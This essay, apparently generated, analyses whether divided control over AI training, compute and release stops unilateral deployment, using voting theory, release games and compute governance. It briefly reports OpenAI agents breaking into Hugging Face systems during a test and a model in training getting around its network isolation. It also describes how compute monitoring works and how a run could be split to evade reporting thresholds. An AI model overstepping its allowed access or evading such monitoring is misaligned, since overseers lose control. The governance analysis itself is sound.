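# Whether divided control over AI training, release and compute prevents unilateral deployment

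## Who decides on training, compute and release

A frontier model is an AI model that ranks among the most capable when it is released. Deploying one normally involves several organisations. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, designs and trains the model, and a compute provider supplies the chips or data centres to train and run it. A government may forbid the release or attach conditions to it, and other companies may resell access. Because these organisations have different interests, dividing control among them can stop any one of them from deploying a dangerous model alone, but only if the others can really refuse and their refusal leaves it no other way to go ahead.

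Deployment, meaning putting a model to use, takes four forms. In a public release, anyone may use the model, usually through a website or a programming interface (API). In a limited release, only customers chosen by the developer may use it. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. In internal use, the developer's own staff and automated systems use the model, either before outsiders get it or without outsiders ever getting it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into two phases, development and deployment, which leaves internal use without an obvious place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment.

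A deployment is unilateral when one party can carry it out even if others who would bear the harm object or had no say, however many people inside the company approved it. A unilateral decision can still be a careful one. In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview widely, and most observers welcomed the decision, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company if it had decided to do so.

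### The path of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It therefore mattered who could have stopped the release.

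OpenAI's management made the first decisions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the large run that it had paused on 28 August. OpenAI also restricted its own staff's access. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation" before internal use, which tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

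OpenAI sets its own rules for these decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes recommendations, which leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". Leadership can also change the rules. As Astra neared release, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

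It is harder to tell how much the board committee can stop. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the committee made recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Later that year, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee would become independent and have authority to delay launches. Management has sometimes stopped itself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company chose the same month not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

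The compute provider's position is strong in principle because chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner can shut a user out of them far more easily than anyone can restrict access to data, algorithms or a trained model. They also warn that cloud companies have a reason to grant too much access, because they profit from it. In OpenAI's account of the Astra pauses, the company ordered every stop and restart itself, and no compute provider played a part.

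On paper, the United States government had a weak role in the sequence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on early government access to new models (number 14409, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*). Developers may voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The order cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not published it a week after Astra's release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the government asked of OpenAI under it.

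Distributors come last. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access within days. A Bulgarian report on the launch, Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, also lists Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, cloud services through which other companies can buy access to models. If both had declined, OpenAI would still have had ChatGPT and its own API, so a distributor in that position can narrow a release but not prevent it.

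### Veto, withdrawal and notification

Debates about oversight often conflate vetoes, powers of withdrawal and rights of notification, which differ in timing and force. A party holds a veto if its refusal is enough, in law or in practice, to stop a deployment before it happens. A party with a power of withdrawal can force the developer to take a deployed model offline, but cannot undo what users have already done with it. A party with a right of notification receives information, but can try to stop or reverse a deployment only through persuasion or an appeal to somebody with the power to do so.

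*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses several options for legislators. Under licensing, a developer needs permission to deploy a model and perhaps even to develop it. Registration and reporting let regulators see what developers are doing, and a supervisory authority can identify and punish breaches. American states have so far chosen disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but an article in Just Security notes that neither law lets a regulator halt a deployment. The article proposes a veto, which would let a regulator test a model before release and keep it off the market if the risk is unacceptable. The veto would apply only when the developer wants to make the model broadly available, so it would not cover training or internal use.

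Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was deployed. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a US export control order of 12 June 2026, according to *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Anthropic could do this because its customers reached the models through a service it controlled. If it had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies that others had downloaded.

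A right to be notified can become a power to approve in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports, citing a memo by Altman, that officials were to approve access to the model "on a customer by customer basis" under the supposedly voluntary review. The wording of the June order left some room for this. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives the government a part in choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, without setting criteria for the choice. It interprets the order as an attempt to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval through voluntary means. TechTarget adds that participation may become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. What would happen if a party refused consent is therefore a better test of whether it holds a veto than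 the legal label is.

### When all must agree and when any may act

Suppose several parties each estimate the net value of releasing a model, where a positive estimate means the party thinks release would do more good than harm. If all of them must agree, the model is released only if even the lowest estimate is positive, so the most cautious party decides. If any of them can release the model alone, the least cautious party decides, because one positive estimate is enough.

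When every party must approve a release, adding another can only make release less likely, and the typical error is blocking a model that should have been released. If any party can release the model alone, each additional one can only make release more likely. The typical error is then releasing a model that almost everyone else judged too dangerous. Parties that only have a right to be told don't affect the likelihood of release in either case.

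AI development combines both arrangements. Each developer heads its own chain, and the developers together form a group. A dangerous model reaches the public if one developer is willing to release it and nobody in that developer's chain refuses. Adding a veto holder to one chain does not constrain the others.

Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties, such as regulators, auditors or an international body, had each cryptographically signed the instruction. They call the idea speculative and compare it with the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, locks that open only when more than one authorised person takes part. Such a system would make it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous effects on others, a danger for which they cite Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). But it would give each veto holder great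 power, and vetoes granted with good intentions have blocked useful projects before. Veto holders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of those details are commercial secrets.

### A release game between a developer and a regulator

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. In this example, the players are a developer with a finished model and a regulator that can veto its release. The developer has private information because it knows whether the model is dangerous, while the regulator knows only that a share *p* of such models are. The developer decides whether to apply for release, and the regulator approves or blocks any application. The payoffs are invented, on the assumption that the regulator cares only about benefit and harm to the public.

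| Outcome | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model, released | 10 | 5 |
| Dangerous model, released | 8 | −20 |
| Either model, not deployed at all | 0 | 0 |
| Safe model, internal use only | 4 | 0 |
| Dangerous model, internal use only | 4 | −12 |

This first case ignores internal use, so a blocked model is worth nothing to anyone. The developer applying only with safe models cannot be part of an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the developer applied only with safe models, the regulator would approve every application, and a developer with a dangerous model would then gain 8 by applying.

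In one equilibrium, the developer applies for approval of every model, so the regulator learns nothing from an application. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, the regulator's expected payoff from approving is 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*. It approves if *p* is below 0.2 and blocks if *p* is above. With *p* at 0.1, it approves everything, and one approval in ten is wrongful because the model should have been stopped. With *p* at 0.3, it blocks everything, and seven blocks in ten are wrongful. The veto doesn't separate dangerous models from safe ones in either case. To separate them, the regulator needs a test of its own, or the developer needs a different payoff. If liability for the damage changed the developer's payoff from releasing a dangerous model from 8 to −3, the developer would hold dangerous models back voluntarily, and the regulator could safely approve every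 application.

Now suppose the developer can use a blocked model internally. This is its outside option, meaning what a party can still do if another refuses to cooperate. Blocking now gives the regulator −12*p* instead of 0, because some of the blocked models do harm inside the company or escape from it. The regulator therefore approves whenever 5 − 25*p* is greater than −12*p*, or when *p* is below 5/13 (about 0.38). At *p* = 0.3 it used to block, but now it approves, since approval gives it −2.5 and blocking gives it −3.6. The regulator has the same legal powers as before and the developer has made no threat, but the veto is worth less because using it prevents less harm.

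### Where final authority should sit

People who favour divided control believe that separated powers check one another. A developer can misread its own tests or rush to beat a competitor, but they argue that neither does damage if someone with other motives has to agree. Others think one party should make such an important decision, either whoever knows the model best or whoever bears the consequences.

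Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares these last two claims. The case for the developer is that it sees dangerous capabilities first. Astra is a good example. In one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the V8 browser engine, the model found and exploited two more that had been unknown. The other claimant is the customer, such as a bank or hospital, that uses the model in its own business. If an AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, the developer does not know whether the customer has approved that firm. The customer does, and it will have to answer for a mistake. Wang calls the danger on the developer's side "authority without consequence".

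Wang scores the developer and the customer on six criteria, and the developer scores higher on only one, the ability to see frontier risks early. The tally deserves little weight on questions of release, because several of the criteria, such as whether approval records survive a change of software supplier, concern the daily running of a business, and Wang acknowledges being close to a product built around the customer's authority. Wang's more careful conclusion is that the developer or another "upstream" authority should decide whether to release a model, the customer should decide whether to permit a particular action, and both should have to agree where both kinds of risk are serious.

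The word "upstream" could mean the developer alone or the developer together with a regulator, and choosing between them is the hardest part. Wang takes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the clearest statement of the case for developers. But according to Wang, Amodei proposes testing and auditing that can block or reverse a release, which would bind developers as well. The argument from consequences does not favour the developer on release either. If someone used Astra to attack a hospital's network, much of the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, who may never have been OpenAI's customers. A government could act on their behalf, but it would need the developer's information, and under the June order it receives a model early only if the developer volunteers it.

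## How requiring several approvals changes the odds

People who want the same outcome can still disagree about whether a model is safe to release, because they see different evidence and make different mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found that when any one member of a group can go ahead alone, the group acts more often than it should, even if every member cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

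One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought rabbits in, but it took only one who thought they would do no harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The most optimistic party decides

Suppose *N* parties are each deciding whether to release a model whose true value to the world is *V*. Nobody knows *V*, so each party forms an estimate, which equals *V* plus a random error, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, a party releases the model by mistake when its error pushes the estimate above zero, which happens with probability *e*. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one party makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

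Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. One party deciding alone releases the model 16% of the time. If any one of five parties can release it, the chance is 58%. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.159⁵, or about 0.01%.

Nobody in this example is reckless or biased, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of five is usually too high. In auctions, this problem is known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it, and so pays too much.

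Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, since any one party can block a beneficial model. If the model's true value is +1 and all five parties must approve, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The table compares this with other decision rules.

| How five parties decide | Harmful model (−1) released | Beneficial model (+1) withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 58% | 0.01% |
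| One party, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party that could act or block alone should make itself less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. It can pool its evidence with the others, as in the averaging row, or keep its own opinion but defer to a vote, a law or a chosen decision-maker. Even an arbitrary rule helps. Letting the tallest person decide, one of their examples, removes the bias but leaves the group exposed to that person's mistakes.

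Parties that cannot communicate can still allow for the curse. Each should ask what the model is probably worth given that everyone else decided against releasing it, because only then does its own decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four parties should act only on an estimate above 1. This cuts the chance that at least one of them releases a model worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a model worth +1 still has a 94% chance of release. The calculation assumes that everyone knows how many parties there are and how large their errors tend to be, which real developers do not.

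### Three checkers and three rules

Wrongly approving a dangerous model and wrongly blocking a safe one need not be equally likely. Suppose three organisations, such as the developer's safety committee, its chip supplier and a government agency, check a model. In this invented example, each wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

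| Approvals needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Any two of the three | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Any one of the three | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| A single checker, with no others | 0.200 | 0.100 |

If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through only when all of them are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2³. A safe model gets through only when all of them are right, so the chance of a wrongful block is 1 − 0.9³. Compared with a single checker, unanimity cuts wrongful approvals by a factor of 25 but nearly triples wrongful blocks. Requiring two approvals out of three does better than a single checker on both counts, though no single checker can then veto a release.

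The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the general theory. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. They compared hierarchies, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they call polyarchies, in which any one member can approve a project. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which a project needs at least *k* approvals from *n* members. If each member approves a certain kind of project with probability *a*, the committee approves it with probability

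Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. Every row of the two tables above follows from this formula, except the one in which the five parties average their estimates.

A hierarchy approves the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, but it carries out fewer checks on average because a project rejected at one level goes no further. With the three checkers above, a committee always carries out three checks, while a hierarchy averages 1.24 for a dangerous model and 2.71 for a safe one. AI releases look more like a hierarchy, since the developer tests a model before anybody else sees it.

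The best rule depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm they do. In the release game of the previous section, the public's payoff was 5 from releasing a safe model and −20 from releasing a dangerous one. With those payoffs, and ignoring internal use, requiring two approvals out of three is best if between about 2% and 39% of models are dangerous, and unanimity is better above that range. If the payoff from a dangerous release were −500 instead, unanimity would be better once 2.5% of models were dangerous. Two people could therefore agree about how reliable the checkers are but disagree about whether each checker should have a veto, because one thinks the worst outcome is a costly data breach and the other thinks it is a pandemic.

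Sah and Stiglitz also found that as a committee grows, the number of approvals required should rise by less than one for each new member. Giving every new member a veto raises it by exactly one, which is too much if the original number was right. A committee of five checkers that requires four approvals lets through 0.7% of dangerous models and blocks 8.1% of safe ones. A committee of three that requires all three approvals does worse on both counts, letting through 0.8% of dangerous models and blocking 27.1% of safe ones.

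It's hard to see how AI governance could adopt the better rule in full. A panel of safety reviewers can decide by counting votes, but a chip owner's or government's power to refuse doesn't come from a vote. A legal ban stops the developer whatever the others think, and so does the chip owner's refusal if the developer has no other source of computing power.

### When one flaw fools everyone

All these figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. That assumption doesn't hold in a common-cause failure, where one cause, such as a flawed test, makes several checks fail together.

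Suppose that 10% of dangerous models have a fault that no checker can detect. Each checker still wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models overall, so it must wrongly approve one in nine of the remaining 90%. The chance that all three approve a dangerous model is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or 0.101. In general, if *c* is the share of dangerous models that fool everyone and *a* is each checker's total rate of wrongful approval, the chance that *n* checkers all approve a dangerous model is

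*c* + (1 − *c*)[(*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is.

| Number of vetoes | Wrongful approval, independent errors | Wrongful approval, 10% fool everyone | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.111 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.344 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.100 | 0.651 |

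The second veto is still worth having, but the third stops only another 1% of dangerous models while blocking another 8% of safe ones. More vetoes cannot bring wrongful approvals below 10%, because nobody can recognise the remaining models as dangerous.

Extra vetoes can make a released model less trustworthy. If 20% of all models are dangerous, 3.3% of those that pass two checkers are dangerous, compared with 6.7% of those that pass ten. Ten checkers let through no more of the dangerous models than two do, but they block most of the safe ones, so dangerous models make up a larger share of those that pass.

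*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective judgment, draws the related conclusion that a court should acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, did. The argument applies when an outsider may have gained control of the judges. A unanimous verdict from a captured court then looks much like one from an honest court, and a single dissent is better evidence that the judges are deciding for themselves.

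A theorem by Moore and Shannon shows that a system with enough unreliable parts, suitably arranged, can be completely reliable. Sah (1991), who discusses the theorem in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, doubts that it is much use to organisations, because it requires an infinite number of parts and therefore an infinite cost. Even an infinite number of checkers would not catch a fault that they all miss.

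Majority voting can tolerate some correlation, according to a result by Krishna Ladha that Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) cite in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their article. Correlation also weakens the curse. If five developers all relied on the same estimate of a model worth −1, the chance that any of them released it would be 16%, as with a single developer, rather than the 58% for independent estimates. Shared information therefore lowers the risk when any developer can release the model, even though it weakens the protection from requiring several approvals.

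### Approving against one's own evidence

So far, each checker has blocked every model that failed its own test. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked in *Convicting the Innocent* whether jurors would behave this way when a conviction requires unanimity, and concluded that jurors who think strategically may vote to convict against their own evidence. Unanimity can then lead to many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals. For AI, approving a release corresponds to voting to convict, and a dangerous model to an innocent defendant.

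Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous and that the three checkers share the public's payoffs of 5 and −20. They should then approve any model with less than a 20% chance of being dangerous. Dangerous models fail a checker's test 80% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If a model fails one checker's test, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 67%, which alone would justify a veto. But that checker's veto matters only if both of the others approve. If they have followed their own tests, their approvals lower the chance of danger to 9%, so the checker approves the model even though it failed the test.

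If every checker always reasoned this way, approvals would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer work. In the equilibrium where all three checkers behave alike, each approves about 15% of the models that fail its own test. Dangerous models then get through 3.4% of the time, instead of 0.8%. In another equilibrium, two checkers follow their tests and the third approves everything.

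Adding checkers lets more dangerous models through, because each checker has more colleagues to rely on. The share that gets through is 5.6% with five checkers and 7.4% with ten. Ten checkers also block 25% of safe models. Requiring only six approvals out of ten would let through 0.6% of dangerous models and block 0.2% of safe ones, since no checker would then have a reason to vote against its own test result.

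Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same reasoning. They advise any party that could act or block alone to imagine that all the others disagree with it. Judged by their own payoffs, this is good advice for the checkers above, because it lets through some safe models they would otherwise have blocked. But someone who gave three parties a veto to keep dangerous models from the public would see four times as many dangerous models released as expected.

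How much this matters depends on the stakes. If the harm from a dangerous release were set at 500, a 9% chance of danger would be far too high, and any of the three checkers would veto a model that failed that checker's test. With five checkers, one who saw the model fail would again be tempted to approve it, even at those stakes, because four approvals from the others would make the failure look like a fluke.

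*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that Feddersen and Pesendorfer left out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. Coughlan added each feature to the model separately and found in both cases that, under fairly general conditions, jurors had no reason to vote against their own evidence and unanimity minimised errors better than any other rule.

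In Coughlan's version of communication, the jurors hold a straw poll before the real vote. The three checkers could do the same by comparing test results. With the original payoffs, they would all approve a model that had failed one test and all block a model that had failed two. Each would still have a veto, but they would release the same models as under a two-out-of-three rule, with wrongful approvals at 10.4%. Gerardi and Yariv show more generally in *Deliberative Voting* that many different voting rules can lead to the same outcomes once people can communicate. Communication therefore improves the decision by the checkers' own standards, but it brings wrongful approvals back down to 0.8% only if they consider a dangerous release bad enough to block a model over one failed test.

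The idea of a mistrial also applies to approving models. If a refusal sends a model back for more testing instead of blocking it for good, a checker that gets a bad result can refuse approval without fearing that it has thrown away a useful model.

Experimental support for the strategic theory is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a similar decision, under majority rule or unanimity and with or without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted roughly this behavior for individuals, but their theory fit group decisions less well.

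Communication also works only if people are honest. A chip supplier that wants a customer's model released may describe a worrying result as minor. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". It would help if checkers shared their evidence as well as their conclusions, and if they ran their tests separately before they talked, so that one checker's mistake did not spread to the rest.

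### The cost of many vetoes

Besides making honest mistakes, a veto holder may refuse in order to get something in return for its consent. The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon modelled this problem, known as the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because too many people have the right to keep others out. It is the reverse of a commons, which is overused because too many people have the right to use it.

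A simple calculation shows how adding veto holders can reduce releases. Suppose that a model's value to its developer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that each veto holder sets its approval fee to maximize its own earnings. A developer releases a model only if it is worth more than all the fees together. A single veto holder charges 1/2, and developers release half of their models. Two veto holders each charge 1/3, so the total is 2/3 and developers release a third of their models. With three veto holders, they release a quarter, and with ten, one in eleven. Three veto holders together also earn less than one would alone, because each ignores the earnings the others lose when its fee prevents a release.

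Approvers may ask for something other than money. A cloud company might ask for exclusive rights to sell the model, and a government might ask for early access. Such demands hold back models that aren't valuable enough to justify meeting them all, whether or not those models are dangerous. The developer of a dangerous model that promises large profits can still meet every demand.

The United Nations Security Council, which Bostrom and colleagues use as an example, shows how hard it can be to tell an honest refusal from a self-interested one. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often vetoed the admission of new UN members, and more recently the United States has blocked criticism of Israel. Governments usually defend their vetoes as serving the common good, and some may mean it. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging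 a cloud company that refused to run a rival's model, citing safety.

Wrongful blocks are easier to correct than wrongful approvals. A veto holder can change its mind next month, but nobody can recall published weights. The case for a veto is therefore stronger for irreversible steps than for steps the developer can undo. Delay still harms people, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find, and they may never learn that it did.

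### Objections to the principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle, also raised the best-known objection to it. They admit it's not at all clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it, because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. In the 2013 version, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published article omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam. Most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so.

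Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Dissent may also have paid off by luck, in which case the principle was good advice even though ignoring it turned out well. Luck rarely lasts for centuries, but they point out that the many separate gambles on science may have been a single large bet that science would do more good than harm. Finally, the curse may have offset an opposite bias. If people used to defer too much to authority, a tendency towards unilateral action would have brought them closer to the right balance.

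People should adopt the principle now if dissent was merely lucky, but adopting it would make things worse if dissent was offsetting an excess of deference that still exists. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the second view. It argues that the pressures against acting alone are as strong as ever, including group loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. It accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but holds that the dangers there are widely understood, so well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

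The historical argument is probably right about science and whistleblowing, but it is weaker when applied to the release of AI models. Developers earn money and prestige by releasing models before their rivals do, so they are mostly under pressure to act, not to defer. They also don't agree about the dangers in the way the essay supposes people do about weapons. A commenter on the essay objects that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, whereas Ellsberg's colleagues may have kept quiet to protect themselves. When people act out of self-interest, their disagreement is weaker evidence that a lone dissenter is mistaken, and counting opinions is a poor guide to who is right.

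Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect them. Armstrong believes the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. The drug researcher can rely on later stages because each one runs its own trials. If an AI developer and the government each relied on the other to catch problems, nobody would be looking for them.

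It is also hard to decide whose opinion should count. The simplest version of the principle asks for a vote among those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this excludes people who could have gained the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the companies that build frontier models would have this bias, since it would exclude anyone who thinks such models are too dangerous to build. Limiting the vote to those able to act could also strengthen groups that are already powerful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which the rest of society would rather see fall apart than cooperate. Giving a vote to everyone the decision affects would avoid both problems, but most of those people have never seen the test results needed to vote sensibly.

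## What cloud and chip companies can stop

In the examples above, a chip supplier could test a model and refuse it just as a government agency could. Real suppliers know much less about the models on their machines, and a developer that one supplier turns away may find another.

### Why chips can serve as a check

Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are detectable and quantifiable as well as excludable, meaning that their owner can shut a user out. A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. Anyone who knows how many chips a customer used, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most computation the customer could have done.

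Few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a run of that size would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and at the time the chips had to be in one place. The paper compares compute providers with banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A regulator would have far fewer compute providers to supervise than banks.

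A chip maker such as Nvidia has a slower influence. It can refuse to sell a developer more chips, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. Its refusal would therefore affect the developer's future models but do little to stop the release of one that is ready.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Only enforcement stops a model directly, but a provider needs information from the other three roles to enforce sensibly.

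As a securer, a provider guards the building, keeps the hardware up to date and controls the network. This matters for divided control because a thief who copies the weights can use them without anyone's approval. The provider can see attempts to break into the parts it runs, but it cannot see how carefully the developer's staff handle passwords or control whom the developer allows to copy the weights. Heim and colleagues thought that ordinary precautions by both the provider and the customer would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They wanted stricter standards for data centres that can train frontier models.

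As a record keeper, a provider mostly stores information it already has. It knows from its billing which hardware each customer rented and for how long, and it tracks power consumption and network traffic to keep the machines working. It does not normally see the customer's code or data. After an accident, the records could help investigators find out who trained the model involved. Providers could already keep these records with the technology available in 2024, but the American rules proposed that year required them to do so only for foreign customers and left domestic developers to report on themselves.

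As a verifier, a provider checks what customers say about themselves and their work. Frontier training is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software recognised AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that real data centres are more varied than the test data, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 50 other jobs.

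A developer might also try to hide a training run by starting it with one provider and continuing it with another, so that neither sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much it uses, because splitting a run this way does not lower the speed.

A provider could recognise the training of a large model but could not tell whether the model was dangerous, which was the largest gap for decisions about release. It could not even confirm that the developer had run a particular safety test without looking at the developer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would help, because it uses a sealed-off part of a chip to let customers prove one fact about their work without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 already had the hardware for it, but the method was still unproven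 in commercial use.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) cites 2025 work on workload attestation, which provides verifiable evidence of which model ran and how much computing power it used. The paper describes this and related hardware as prototypes. Even a finished version could prove only that a developer had run a test, and the provider would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

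A cloud provider can cut off a customer's whole account, and providers already do this to customers who break their rules. In 2024, a provider could not block one of a customer's models and leave the others running, because it could not tell them apart without access to code or data. To stop a single model, it would have had to shut down everything the developer ran on its machines, including products that other businesses relied on. It could also take a milder step, such as limiting the customer's computing power while it investigated.

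### Refusing to train and refusing to serve

A cloud company can stop a model from being finished by refusing to supply computing power during training. The developer may keep the partly trained weights, but it needs another very large group of connected chips to continue training, and the few companies that own one may have promised it to other customers.

After training, the developer can move the finished weights to another data centre. Running the model for customers (serving) is also easier to divide than training, because each copy can run separately on a small share of the chips. The developer can therefore spread copies over several providers or begin with fewer customers. A large provider's refusal could still limit the size of a release for a time, since the available computing power determines how many copies can run and how fast. But a refusal at this stage comes late in the process.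 When OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold, the weights already existed and the release was two days away.

Refusing during training, when a provider can do most to stop a model, has a drawback too. Nobody can test the finished model yet, so the provider has less evidence than it would later and has to judge by the size of the run, the developer's record or the behaviour of earlier models.

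### When a threat to refuse works

A simple game shows what a provider's refusal achieves. The provider first chooses whether to serve a dangerous model. If it refuses, the developer can give up or move to another provider at a switching cost of *c*, which includes the price of the move and the income lost while waiting. Releasing the model is worth 8 to the developer, as in the release game. Suppose the provider earns 3 from serving the model but loses 5 if anybody releases it, because its reputation suffers and it cares about the public.

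| Outcome | Developer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Provider serves the model | 8 | −2 |
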